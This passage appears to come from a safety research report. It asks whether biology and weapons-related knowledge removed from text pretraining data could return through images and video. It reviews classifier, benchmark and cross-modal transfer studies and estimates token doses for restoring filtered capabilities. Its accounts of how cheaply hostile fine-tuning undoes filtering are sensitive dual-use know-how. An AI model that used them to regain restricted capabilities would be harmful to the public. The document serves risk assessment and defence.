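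A proper count would need a targeted search. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, ran one for other harms to collect unsafe images for training a classifier. They first searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, with an image classifier that needs little compute. They then ran four larger models on the candidates and kept only the images that all four assigned to the same harmful category. This gives a clean set of examples but a poor estimate of how many exist, because it discards any harmful image that even one model classifies differently. A proper count would also require sampling the discarded images and having specialists look for what the search missed.

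To estimate *v*, the fraction of filtered-out facts that images and video still show, researchers would have to list the facts that the filter removed and search the images and video for each one. Even a complete count of hazardous images and videos would not be enough, because a thousand copies of one diagram show the same few facts, while a single long film might show dozens. The list of removed facts would be safe to publish only for a proxy domain.

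### The visual part of laboratory skill

The argument that visual data matter rests partly on the idea that people learn laboratory skills by seeing as well as reading. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt to test AI models on this kind of knowledge. It comes from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests models before release. SecureBio describes 322 questions on the "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge" needed for practical virology, mostly about troubleshooting experiments. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out overtly hazardous material. In the multiple-response form, the model must select every correct answer, so guessing helps much less than on WMDP-Bio.

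Anthropic reports that the experts who took the test averaged 22.1 percent. The leading models now score more than twice that. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. That was higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test, though experts often answered only some of the questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports 55 percent for Claude Opus 5, 58 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 59 percent for Mythos 5.

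Small differences between these scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 percent and Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found variations of the test in all three company reports it examined, and each gave a different set of details.

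The test's design supports the claim that practical virology is partly visual, since its makers considered visual knowledge essential to the work. The scores are much weaker evidence of what models learned from pictures. A model can combine a picture in the question with knowledge it got entirely from written protocols. SecureBio also plots results for a text-only subset, so some questions have no picture.

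OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a text-only model, on a related set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, under the heading of multimodal troubleshooting. Every model in the comparison beat the human average of 40 percent. gpt-oss must have relied on the wording of the questions and what it knew from text, with web search in some runs. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that an open-weight model built for programming scored about as well as the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Visual knowledge may still matter in a laboratory, but these results suggest that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model has it.

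A person may also learn much more from a film than a model does. Someone who watches a demonstration can copy the movements, compare their result with the one on screen and try again. A model has to turn what it learned into something a user can apply, such as an explanation, a drawing or a comment on the user's photograph. Some of a technician's skill, such as knowing how much resistance to expect from a tool, isn't visible in the film to either a person or a model.

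A model can learn from far more pictures than anyone could look at, and it can learn a general skill from them rather than particular facts. SecureBio's experts showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted them correctly. It could hardly have memorised them, so it must have applied a more general ability to read scientific images. Much of that ability presumably comes from harmless figures, which no hazard filter would or should remove.

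A would-be attacker can watch a public film without a model, so leaving the film in the training data adds risk only if the model makes its content easier to find, understand or use. The model might well do that for a novice who wouldn't know which film to look for.

### Filtering the pictures themselves

A developer can filter visual data directly by having a model describe each picture and then running a text filter over the descriptions. Oh and colleagues captioned their 490 million images with an open model of 35 billion weights, which shows that this step is practical at scale. But the filter can't catch a hazard that the description leaves out. They told the captioner to write as a user of an image generator would, starting with the main subject and going on to the scene and the camera framing. Such a caption might include gloves, a bench and soft lighting but omit what the person is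 doing with their hands.

Better instructions could improve captions considerably. When Oh and colleagues kept the same captioner and changed only its instructions, the number of claims per caption that the image supported rose by 3.0 to 3.6. They wanted descriptions that help an image generator, but a developer could ask for the apparatus, the materials and the apparent purpose of the procedure. The captioner would need to know enough science to recognise them.

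The alternative is to classify the image itself. Xu, Pan and colleagues built SafeVision from small vision-language models and report 92.0 percent accuracy on one test set and 91.3 percent on another, which is 8.6 and 15.5 percentage points better than GPT-4o. SafeVision takes about 300 milliseconds per image, over 16 times faster than GPT-4o. Users can add a category of harm by describing it in the prompt, without retraining the model.

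At that speed, checking all 353 million images in OBELICS would take about 29,000 hours on one machine, or a little over a day on a thousand. Video would take much longer. The 13 million hours in LAION-BVD come to 47 billion images at one frame per second, which would take a thousand machines more than five months to check. Checking only one in ten of those frames would cut this to about 16 days, but still frames can miss the movements that make a demonstration useful. Processing many images at once would reduce all of these times.

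The accuracy figures are harder to apply. None of SafeVision's categories covers CBRN material, and 2,213 of the 2,863 images in its second test set came from image generators. Chen and colleagues had trouble moving from synthetic documents to real ones, and the same could happen with images. A written definition of a hazardous technique also helps only if the classifier can recognise that technique in an image. SecureBio has partly defined what counts as hazardous in its BioTIER benchmark, a set of 542 prompts that experts sorted into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, partly to guide decisions about what to exclude from pretraining. The prompts would need visual counterparts to test an image filter.

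False alarms matter less here than they do when a company moderates its users' pictures. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the images in OBELICS, the developer would lose 3.5 million pictures and still have almost 350 million. O'Brien and colleagues deleted a much larger share of their documents, over 8 percent. False alarms would do more harm if they were concentrated in ordinary biology, because the model would lose the pictures it needs to be useful to biologists.

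Many developers already use filters that assess images and text together, but for quality rather than safety. *20/20 Vision Language Models* describes filters that remove malformed or uninformative examples, as part of a curation process that raised average scores on 20 public tests by 11.7 percentage points. DatologyAI tuned these filters to keep rare but useful examples. Such filters would keep something like a clear film of an unusual laboratory technique, so developers can't count on quality filtering to remove hazardous material.

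## Whether models can state in words what they learned from images

What a model can learn from a picture depends on its training objective, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objective, which counts only errors in predicting text. Some models, including unified ones, are also trained to predict the picture. This difference matters a great deal for content that appears only in images.

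### What the training objective rewards

When only text counts, training reduces

−[log *p*(*w*₁ | picture) + log *p*(*w*₂ | picture, *w*₁) + …],

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the words that accompany the picture, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each correct word. The picture appears only to the right of the bar, as an aid to predicting the words.

If a silent film of a technique has a title that gives only the laboratory's name, training rewards the model for recognising the laboratory, perhaps from a logo or the colour of the benches. It doesn't reward the model for following the technician's hands, because no word in the title depends on them. Visual-only content is by definition missing from the accompanying words, so this kind of training does little to teach it.

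A model may still learn a little from parts of an image that it isn't trained to predict. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a three-digit "favourite number" on photographs of invented people and trained a model to name the person in each. The training error did not include the picture, and no question mentioned the number. After 100 passes through the data, the team measured the model's error in naming the person when the photograph had the right number and when it had someone else's. In randomly chosen pairs with one photograph of each kind, the error was lower for the one with the right number about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The model had therefore retained some information about the number, but it almost never gave the number when asked directly.

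Each person had one fixed number, so the number was a clue to the name and the objective favored learning it, although Wen and colleagues describe it as irrelevant to the task. The model would probably learn less about a detail that had no connection to the words.

When the picture is also a target, the error has two parts:

*L* = *a* × *L*(text) + *b* × *L*(picture),

where *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. Details that no caption mentions now matter too. What the picture term measures differs between designs. Some models predict codes that stand for patches of the image, others learn to remove noise from it, and Zhang and colleagues have theirs predict the next patch as described by a separate image encoder that training leaves unchanged. A model of that last kind can't learn details that the encoder discards.

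In the product *v* × *m* × *t*, training a model to predict pictures should raise *m*, the fraction of the visible facts that the model learns. It does not directly raise *t*, the fraction of those learned facts that the model can put into words, because the objective rewards producing the right picture after a name. A model could do that perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about the picture.

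### What picture training does to a model's handling of text

Researchers can test the text-only objective by comparing a language model with a version of it that was later trained on images. *A failure of Imagination* does this by giving models a short program that draws line segments at given coordinates, in shuffled order, and asking how many rectangles and how many trapeziums the drawing contains. The vision-trained Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral models did far better when given the image than when given the code. From the code alone, they did about as well as the text-only models they were built from. The researchers also looked for visual structure in the models' internal activity while they processed the code, and found no more of it in the vision-trained versions.

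The researchers then trained a model to produce, from the code alone, the internal activity that seeing the picture would have caused. This training included no counting questions, but the model still got better at counting from code, even on drawings more complex than those in the training. So the poor transfer came at least partly from the training method.

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found an improvement on text. They compared seven pairs of models, one with vision training and one without, on questions about written scene descriptions that required knowing which categories things belong to, such as that a dog is an animal. The vision-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs. But when the team asked directly whether a cat is an animal, or a vehicle, the two models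 did equally well in most pairs, and their internal organisation of categories was nearly identical. Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training helped the models use knowledge they already had. A filtered model lacks that knowledge, so this kind of training benefit would help it much less.

### Naming people from a description

The results most favorable to transfer come from the main experiment by Wen and colleagues. They invented 100 people, each with a name, a set of photographs and a set of written descriptions. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to name each person from photographs alone or from descriptions alone. They tested it on photographs and descriptions it had not seen.

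In one series of runs, models trained on photographs correctly named everyone from new photographs and 62 to 68 percent of people from descriptions. Models trained on descriptions named everyone from new descriptions but only about 35 percent of people from photographs. Guessing would score 1 percent, so a good deal of what the models learned transferred in both directions, and more transferred from images to text than from text to images.

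Larger models did not close the gap. The team trained versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and the larger ones were more accurate on both photographs and descriptions. But the transfer rate, meaning how much accuracy in the untaught form rises with accuracy in the taught form, stayed nearly the same. Using many different photographs of each person also raised accuracy without improving the transfer rate. Telling the model in the prompt to recall what it had learned from the other kind of data made no significant difference.

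Adding captioned pictures raised the transfer rate, provided that they resembled the training data. Synthetic portraits with matching descriptions had this effect, but captioned everyday photographs from COCO, a standard public collection, did not. A text filter leaves harmless laboratory pictures and their captions in place. These might be similar enough to an uncaptioned hazardous picture to help a model put it into words, though nobody has tested this with laboratory images.

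However, the name that the model had to give appeared as text in its training data. The model learned to attach a written name to an appearance, and the experiment tested whether it could recognise the same appearance from a description. With visual-only content, the user knows the name of a technique, and the model has to state what only the picture showed. The experiment didn't include the equivalent question, which would have been what colour a named person's hair is.

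Some of the runs came closer to testing that question. The team trained models to give both a person's name and their favourite number from a photograph, again as text. When given the name and asked for the number, the models were right 7 percent of the time. They had learned to connect the photograph to the name and to the number, but not the name to the number. Models that learned both from written descriptions instead scored 8 percent, so the main obstacle was failing to connect the name to the number, and learning from pictures made this no worse.

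*BLEnD-Vis*, the test of everyday cultural knowledge, also supplied its answers as text. Training on picture questions, such as which region a pictured food comes from, raised scores on text-only questions by an average of 4.0 percentage points, while training on the text questions raised scores on the picture questions by 16.2 points. The researchers kept the training and test question templates separate so that the same facts wouldn't appear in both, so the 4-point gain can't come from models recalling facts they learned from the pictures. It may reflect practice with the format or better use of what the models already knew, as in the category study by Qin and colleagues.

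### Drawing a thing without being able to describe it

Aerni and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a picture when given its name, which is the ability that matters for visual-only content. They chose nine famous film posters, which appear often in training data but seldom with a full written description. In August 2025 they asked ChatGPT-5 to draw each poster from memory and, in a separate conversation, to describe it. Another model drafted a checklist of details for each poster and graded the results, and the researchers checked the grading by hand.

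The drawings failed about 6 percent of the checklist and the descriptions about 45 percent. Roughly three quarters of the descriptions' errors were wrong or invented details, although the prompt asked for accuracy over completeness. In one description, Harry Potter held a wand where the poster shows a sword. A model that described a laboratory technique this way would be a poor guide, because a user who had never seen the technique couldn't tell the invented details from the real ones.

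The 45 percent is probably somewhat too high. After a first look at the drawings and descriptions, the team added the worst invented details to the checklist as things that should not appear. Nearly all of them came from the descriptions, so the descriptions were bound to fail those items. But a sevenfold difference is too large for the checklist alone to explain. The result also rests on one model, since the Gemini and Grok models the team tried couldn't draw the posters accurately.

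The controlled experiments give cleaner evidence. The team fine-tuned two smaller open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. Each portrait had a different combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories. Both models drew these features accurately. On multiple-choice questions about the same features, their accuracy was about a third as high, barely above the roughly 20 percent expected from guessing.

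To test whether the models had only memorised the pictures, the team gave made-up names to individual shapes, colours, positions and patterns, and trained the models on 80 percent of the possible combinations. The models could then draw combinations they had never seen, so they had learned what each name stood for. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 percent of its images, but it did worse than guessing when asked in words which position a name referred to. On shapes, it scored 23 percent, slightly better than the 14 percent expected from guessing.

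The fine-tuning changed only the part of each model that also produces text, and left the image encoders and decoders unchanged. So the models couldn't state the knowledge in words even though it was stored in weights they use to produce text.

Aerni and colleagues suspect that the cause is the direction of the training examples. After a film's title, a web page is more likely to show the poster than to describe it. They compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to learn that B is A. If they are right, models lack practice at describing images from memory, and a developer could provide that practice.

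### Facts that appear only in pictures

Li and colleagues ran the closest available test of visual-only content in models that predict pictures. They invented facts, such as the number on Arvenbrock's jersey, with 50 in each of seven categories, and made about 25 images of each fact. They used a language model to check that neither the captions nor the invented names revealed the facts.

They trained three unified models, BAGEL, GLM-Omni and SenseNova-U1. They mixed in 10,000 unrelated written questions with answers to get the models used to the format of the written test. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model then drew and stated the facts correctly. Guessing among the possible values would average 16.0 percent on the written questions.

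| Model | Drawn correctly (%) | Stated correctly (%) | Stated after written practice (%) | Stated after practice with drawing (%) | The same, drawing before answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0 | 14.6 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Without further help, only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing on average, and most of its lead came from one category, saying which of two countries on an invented map was larger. It got 34 of those 50 questions right, where guessing would get about 25. That is suggestive, but with three models and seven categories, one or two good scores could occur by chance. SenseNova-U1 drew 88 percent of the jersey numbers correctly but stated none of them correctly.

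The team then gave the models practice at linking pictures to answers by adding written questions and answers about the facts for half of the invented subjects. A further version, which they call interleaved alignment, also included responses in which the model draws the subject, describes the drawing and then answers. They tested the models on the other half, whose facts had appeared only in pictures.

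Interleaved practice raised all three averages, to 17.1, 26.9 and 28.6 percent, but the gains were uneven. SenseNova-U1 rose from 20 to 84 percent on shapes, and GLM-Omni rose from 20 to 64. GLM-Omni also rose from 0 to 40 percent on the arrangement of stripes on a flag. Over the same training, SenseNova-U1 fell from 20 to 4 percent on colours and from 32 to 16 on counts. All three models still scored zero on jersey numbers and book titles. With only 25 test facts per category, a single answer moves a score by 4 points, but the gains on shapes are far too big to be luck. BAGEL's average remains indistinguishable from guessing.

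So practice on some subjects can let a model state in words facts about other subjects that it learned only from pictures. Drawing was an essential part of that practice. When the team kept GLM-Omni's mixed responses the same but stopped counting errors in their pictures, the model's average fell from 26.9 to 13.7 percent.

Letting the models draw before answering helped further. GLM-Omni's average rose to 41.1 percent, and its score on jersey numbers rose from zero to 36. Aerni and colleagues had suggested that a model might get around modal aphasia by drawing what it remembers and then reading its own drawing. A user could ask a question and get an answer entirely in text, and would not need to know that the model had drawn a picture.

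These results allow a rough estimate of *t*. With scores corrected for guessing in each category, SenseNova-U1 could state about 7 percent of the facts and draw 61 percent before the linking practice, so *t* was about 0.1. After interleaved practice, it correctly stated 44 percent of the facts it drew correctly, compared with 33 percent for BAGEL and 31 percent for GLM-Omni. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, so *t* was lower than these figures, but it was clearly no longer close to zero for the two stronger models.

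### Pretraining with pictures from the start

All the experiments with invented facts further trained a finished model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, instead trained models from scratch on text and images together. The researchers held the text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation training. Scores on 11 language tests, including two of general knowledge, rose and fell slightly with no clear trend. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that visual data has minimal effect on language performance, whereas text improves performance on images.

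If models easily turned what they learned from pictures into written knowledge, the language scores should rise with that much added visual data. But most questions on these tests concern things people write about a great deal, so the models could have learned many facts that appear only in pictures without scoring higher.

A second experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from all the captions and questions used to train the model to understand pictures, but kept it in the examples used to train the model to generate pictures. The model did no better on picture questions about yellow things than a model trained without the concept in either kind of example. The result was the same for shapes, sizes and spatial relations, but counting showed a slight benefit.

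However, when the researchers later taught the missing colours and shapes directly, models that had already learned to draw them caught up faster than models that had not. Their accuracy was 13 to 27 percentage points higher, averaged over the 2,000 steps of this extra training. This may be the more troubling result for a developer who filters text. O'Brien and colleagues judged their filtered models by how much hostile fine-tuning they withstood, and a model that had already learned from pictures might need less fine-tuning to learn the filtered material. But the questions in the Meta study all came with a picture, so it isn't known whether text-only learning would speed up in the same way.

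Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. They continued pretraining existing models on a large collection of scientific PDFs, making two versions of each model. One version trained on text that software had extracted from the pages. The other trained on images of the same pages, without captions, and learned to predict each patch from those before it. Both versions also trained on the same ordinary text and then had the same fine-tuning.

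The models trained on page images did better on text-only tests than those trained on extracted text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vision-language model Qwen 3.5 scored 79.3 percent after training on images and 76.2 percent after training on extracted text. Llama 3.1, originally a text-only model, scored 47.1 percent with images and 43.9 percent with text. The page images took up a quarter as many tokens as the extracted text.

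Training on pictures can improve written answers, even without captions, but it is less clear that the improvement came from visual-only content. A scientific page is mostly legible writing, and a model that learns to predict images of pages may be learning to read them. Some of the improvement was probably in reasoning, since scores also rose on competition mathematics, which requires few facts from research papers. The extracted text may also have been a weak baseline, since training on it lowered Qwen 3.5's GPQA score from its initial 77.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on natural images or video.

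Their result does matter for filtering if developers start to train on page images. A filter that deletes only the extracted text of a hazardous paper would leave the whole paper, including its words, in the training data, so developers would have to delete the page images too.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The results disagree partly because some experiments changed the input between training and testing, while others changed the output. In the naming experiment by Wen and colleagues, models were trained on photographs and tested on descriptions, but always answered with a written name. The experiments by Aerni and colleagues and by Li and colleagues kept a name as the input and changed the output from a picture to words. Models seem to handle a new kind of input much better than a new kind of output.

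Two studies of transfer from text to pictures fit this pattern. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to an image encoder and taught it to identify specific things in pictures, such as sparrows, using questions that never included the word "bird". The model could still say at better than chance whether a picture contained a bird, using what it had learned from text. Its output was still a written yes or no, although the input was new.

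Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, changed the output instead. They used text to edit facts inside unified models, such as making a model say that apples are blue, and then checked whether the model's drawings reflected the edits. The edits succeeded in text up to about 92 percent of the time, but the best combination of model and editing method produced correct images only 18.5 percent of the time. When the model wrote out the relevant fact before drawing, accuracy rose by up to 18.6 percentage points. Something similar happened when Li and colleagues let their models draw before answering. In both cases, the model first produced the knowledge in the form in which it had learned it, then converted it to the other form.

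Wen and colleagues found better transfer from image to text, and *BLEnD-Vis* found better transfer from text to image, but they measured different things. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise people it had been taught, while *BLEnD-Vis* tested whether training improved a model's answers to new questions. The *BLEnD-Vis* average also depends heavily on one of its four models, PaliGemma2, which gained 40 points on picture questions after training on text. The other three gained about 8 points on average.

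Training on page images doesn't fit the pattern, because the models improved even though both the input and the output changed. The most likely reason is that the pages were full of writing and the models were also training on ordinary text, so the two kinds of data overlapped heavily. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of matching page images and texts became much more alike. Uncaptioned film of someone working at a bench has no such overlap with text.

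A chatbot that answers a written question about a technique it has only seen in images is in the harder situation, where it must produce a new kind of output. The results of Aerni and colleagues and Li and colleagues are therefore a better guide to the risk than the 62 to 68 percent in the naming experiment.

### From invented facts to laboratory procedures

A model can't have learned invented facts anywhere but the pictures, so if it states Arvenbrock's number correctly more often than chance allows, it learned the number from them. An experiment with real laboratory knowledge couldn't identify the source as reliably unless the researchers had controlled everything the model read. The experiments with invented facts also show that learning to draw something doesn't by itself enable a model to describe it.

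Fine-tuning experiments are a much less reliable guide to how much a model would pick up during pretraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned for between 1,500 and 4,000 steps, starting from models whose ways of reading and drawing were already set. A model that sees pictures and text together from the start has far more opportunity to connect the two. It also sees many well-captioned pictures, which could replace the linking practice that Li and colleagues had to add. For this reason alone, fine-tuning experiments probably underestimate transfer.

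ChatGPT-5 described the posters badly even though they were part of its original training, which is some evidence against expecting a big improvement. But this was one model in 2025, and its developer may not have tried to solve the problem.

A jersey number is also unusually arbitrary. Nothing else the model knows makes 10 more likely than 11, so it either remembers the number or fails. But the steps of a procedure have reasons, so a model that knows ordinary biology could work out part of what a film showed, or correct a step it half remembered. This would make procedures easier to recover than invented facts, though the model would be relying partly on the harmless text that the filter left in.

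However, the invented facts had easy answers. Every model had already learned the words "red", "square" and "ten", and only had to link them to a new name. A filtered model might lack the words for what its training images show, since the filter is meant to remove the texts that use them. It could perhaps describe the movements in everyday language, but a vague description might leave out important details.

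Length makes procedures harder still. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model states each one correctly with probability 0.44, the rate SenseNova-U1 reached after interleaved practice on facts it could draw. If the steps were independent, the model would get all ten right about once in 3,700 attempts. Even at 0.9 per step, it would succeed only about a third of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a user with some training could fill gaps or spot mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty for anyone but a novice. Still, a model can score respectably on single facts and be unable to give a usable account of a long procedure.

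None of the invented facts involved movement. Each could be read off a single still image, whereas much of what a demonstration adds to a written protocol is timing, order and handling. Li and colleagues call for tests on natural visual data. Their models also had trouble with arrangement in still images. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1, for example, never drew the stripes of an invented flag correctly. Because the models had apparently not learned such pictures, their poor written answers about them are not evidence about whether knowledge transfers from images to text.

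## How much visual material it would take to restore a filtered capability

A model that is good at putting pictures into words can still recover little of a filtered capability if its training data contain hardly any relevant pictures. Nobody has the measurements to test this argument properly, but a rough estimate shows which measurements would matter most.

Let *N* be the number of images and video clips in the training data, and *p* the share of them that have hazardous visual-only content. Let *k* be the usable content of one such item, expressed as the number of text tokens that would teach the model as much. As before, *t* is the fraction of what the model learned that it can put into words. Then

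*E* = *N* × *p* × *k* × *t*

is roughly how much hazardous text the pictures put back, in tokens. Researchers have measured how many tokens of text restore a filtered capability, which gives *E* something to be compared with. It is a measure of volume, not of coverage, so duplicates of one diagram raise *E* without adding facts.

### Two cases with invented inputs

Nobody knows the true inputs, so the values here are only illustrative. *N* is 5 billion, a little over twice the number of captioned images in Flamingo's training data, and *k* is 50 tokens, or about two sentences.

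In a sparse case, one item in 100 million is hazardous and *t* is 0.1, about the value for SenseNova-U1 before it was trained to link pictures to answers. The training data contain 50 hazardous items, equivalent to 2,500 tokens, and the equivalent of 250 tokens transfers to text.

In a dense case, one item in 100,000 is hazardous and *t* is 0.5, slightly better than SenseNova-U1's result after practice. There are then 50,000 hazardous items, equivalent to 2.5 million tokens, and multiplying by *t* leaves 1.25 million.

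The dense result is 5,000 times the sparse one, with a factor of 1,000 coming from *p* and a factor of 5 from *t*. Better experiments on transfer would therefore narrow the range much less than a better estimate of *p* would. For now *p* is a guess, because existing audits of image collections looked for other kinds of harm. The value of *k* is also uncertain. Fifty tokens may suit a still image, but a long film of a procedure could be equivalent to thousands. With *k* at 5,000, the dense case would give 125 million tokens.

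For comparison, three studies tried to restore filtered capabilities in language models by training them on more text. Glarou and Jaggi needed about 100,000 tokens of biomedical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens without fully overcoming their filter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. Those models needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, or 92 million when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

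| Study | Filtered subject | Measure of recovery | Dose in tokens | Sparse case (250 tokens) | Dense case (1.25 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | About 100,000 | 1/400 of the dose | 12.5 times the dose |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Predicting biology articles | 85 to 92 million | About 1/350,000 | About 1/70 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-adjacent biology | Answering test questions | 305 million or more | Less than 1/1,000,000 | 1/240 or less |

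The sparse case falls far short of every dose. The dense case exceeds one of them comfortably and is nowhere near the other two.

It helps to turn the formula around and ask how common hazardous items would have to be for *E* to equal a given dose *D*:

*p* = *D* / (*N* × *k* × *t*).

With *t* at 0.1, the dose from Glarou and Jaggi requires one hazardous item in 250,000, and the dose from O'Brien and colleagues requires about one in 80. It is hard to believe that one image in 80 shows a hazardous technique, so if the larger dose is right, the argument from sparsity is very strong for still images. If the smaller dose is right, the argument depends on whether the true share of hazardous images is below one in 250,000, which nobody currently knows.

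### Why the doses are so far apart

Part of the gap arises because the studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured prediction, which improves when a model learns the style of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, where style helps much less.

Glarou and Jaggi found that two models can both regain the ability to predict medical papers and still differ in how well they answer medical questions. Besides plain filtering, they tested a method that also makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model on medical papers, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Even after they fine-tuned it well beyond that point, it did worse on medical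 questions than the model trained with filtering alone, although both had regained their ability to predict medical papers.

A developer who used this method might raise the dose above the 1.25 million tokens of the dense case. But the method works directly only on documents the filter found. Glarou and Jaggi point out that it counteracts learning from missed documents only if its effect generalises to them. The same would apply to missed pictures.

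The models also had different amounts to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi removed whole documents, but medical remarks scattered through other documents stayed in, as did most of biology. O'Brien and colleagues' term search caught more of the relevant material in ordinary text. Their unfiltered model had also trained on far more text than Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, so a filtered model presumably had more to relearn to match it.

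The evidence conflicts on whether larger models need more data to recover a filtered capability. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens at every size from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, with no sign that the amount rose with size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that larger models needed more. Their models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and later fine-tuned the models on them. For models of up to 35 million weights, recovery took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP here is a billion billion arithmetic operations). At 3 billion weights, it took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs and a larger fraction of the pretraining data. Proteins may differ from prose in this respect, but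 the disagreement makes it unsafe to extrapolate the amount needed from small models to large ones.

The most expensive recovery in the protein study cost about $47 to $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. Computing is too cheap to stop an attacker, so any lasting protection has to come from the scarcity of relevant data.

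All these doses come from fine-tuning, where the model trains on one subject without interruption after the rest of its training. Glarou and Jaggi also picked the settings that restored each model fastest. Hazardous pictures in pretraining would be scattered among billions of unrelated ones, so each would probably teach the model less. *E* might have to be several times larger than a fine-tuning dose to have the same effect, but no experiment has measured the ratio.

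### When a filter misses some of its target

A better comparison for scattered pictures is text that a filter fails to remove, because the model is trained on both during pretraining. Rathi and Radford studied such failures by flipping a random share of their own filter's token labels, which left some medical tokens in and removed some harmless ones. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and flipping one label in ten raises that to about 19 percent.

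In experiments with models of up to 521 million weights, when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Once the rate was high, further errors made little difference. A nearly complete filter is therefore much less effective than a complete one.

Shilov and colleagues found something similar in a simpler setting. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. With an ordinary filter, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. Their alternative method confines Spanish to a removable part of the network, much as GRAM does with virology, and it lost its effect more slowly.

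Both experiments, however, involved far larger leaks than the sparse case. Roughly half of the 1.2 billion tokens of stories were Spanish, so missing 1 percent of the Spanish would leave about 6 million tokens. Rathi and Radford's largest models for this test trained on about 10 billion tokens. If a subject made up a twentieth of that text, a filter that missed an extra 1 percent of the subject would leave in 5 million more tokens. Even the dense case is only a quarter of that. The experiments show that filters are sensitive to errors of a few percent, but they provide little evidence about errors of a few parts per million.

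Rathi and Radford found that a filter can compensate for a poor classifier if its threshold is set so low that it removes almost anything that might be medical. This also removes harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. For pictures, this works only if the filter has text to score.

Their warning that a very capable model might learn from a few missed samples also bears on how much material is needed. If that happened, the trend with model size would be "U-shaped", with filtering losing effectiveness again in the largest models. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They think filtering would still be useful in that case, because a model with so little to go on would have to reason at length before answering, which would give a monitoring system more to catch.

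### How often a model has to meet a fact

Research on how models learn facts gives reason to doubt that a handful of samples would be enough to restore a filtered capability today. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on questions about a person or thing rises strongly with the number of training documents that mention it, as *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) recounts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size.

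Small models can need a subject to fill a large share of their training data before they learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and checked whether models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30 percent of its training text, but about 80 percent of the details when the share was 40 percent. More training didn't help when the share was below the threshold. A model with 70 million weights, trained at a share of 20 percent, saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

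The explanation that Gu and colleagues give is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever reduces its overall error most. A fact that seldom comes up isn't worth the space. They derive a threshold frequency,

*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α + 1),

where *M* is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly its error on web text falls as capacity grows. In their experiments the exponent α + 1 came out at about 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They found a similar relationship in three families of published models, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for how often facts appear. If the relationship continues to much larger models, it supports Rathi and Radford's warning, since facts too rare for today's small research models would be well within reach of a big one.

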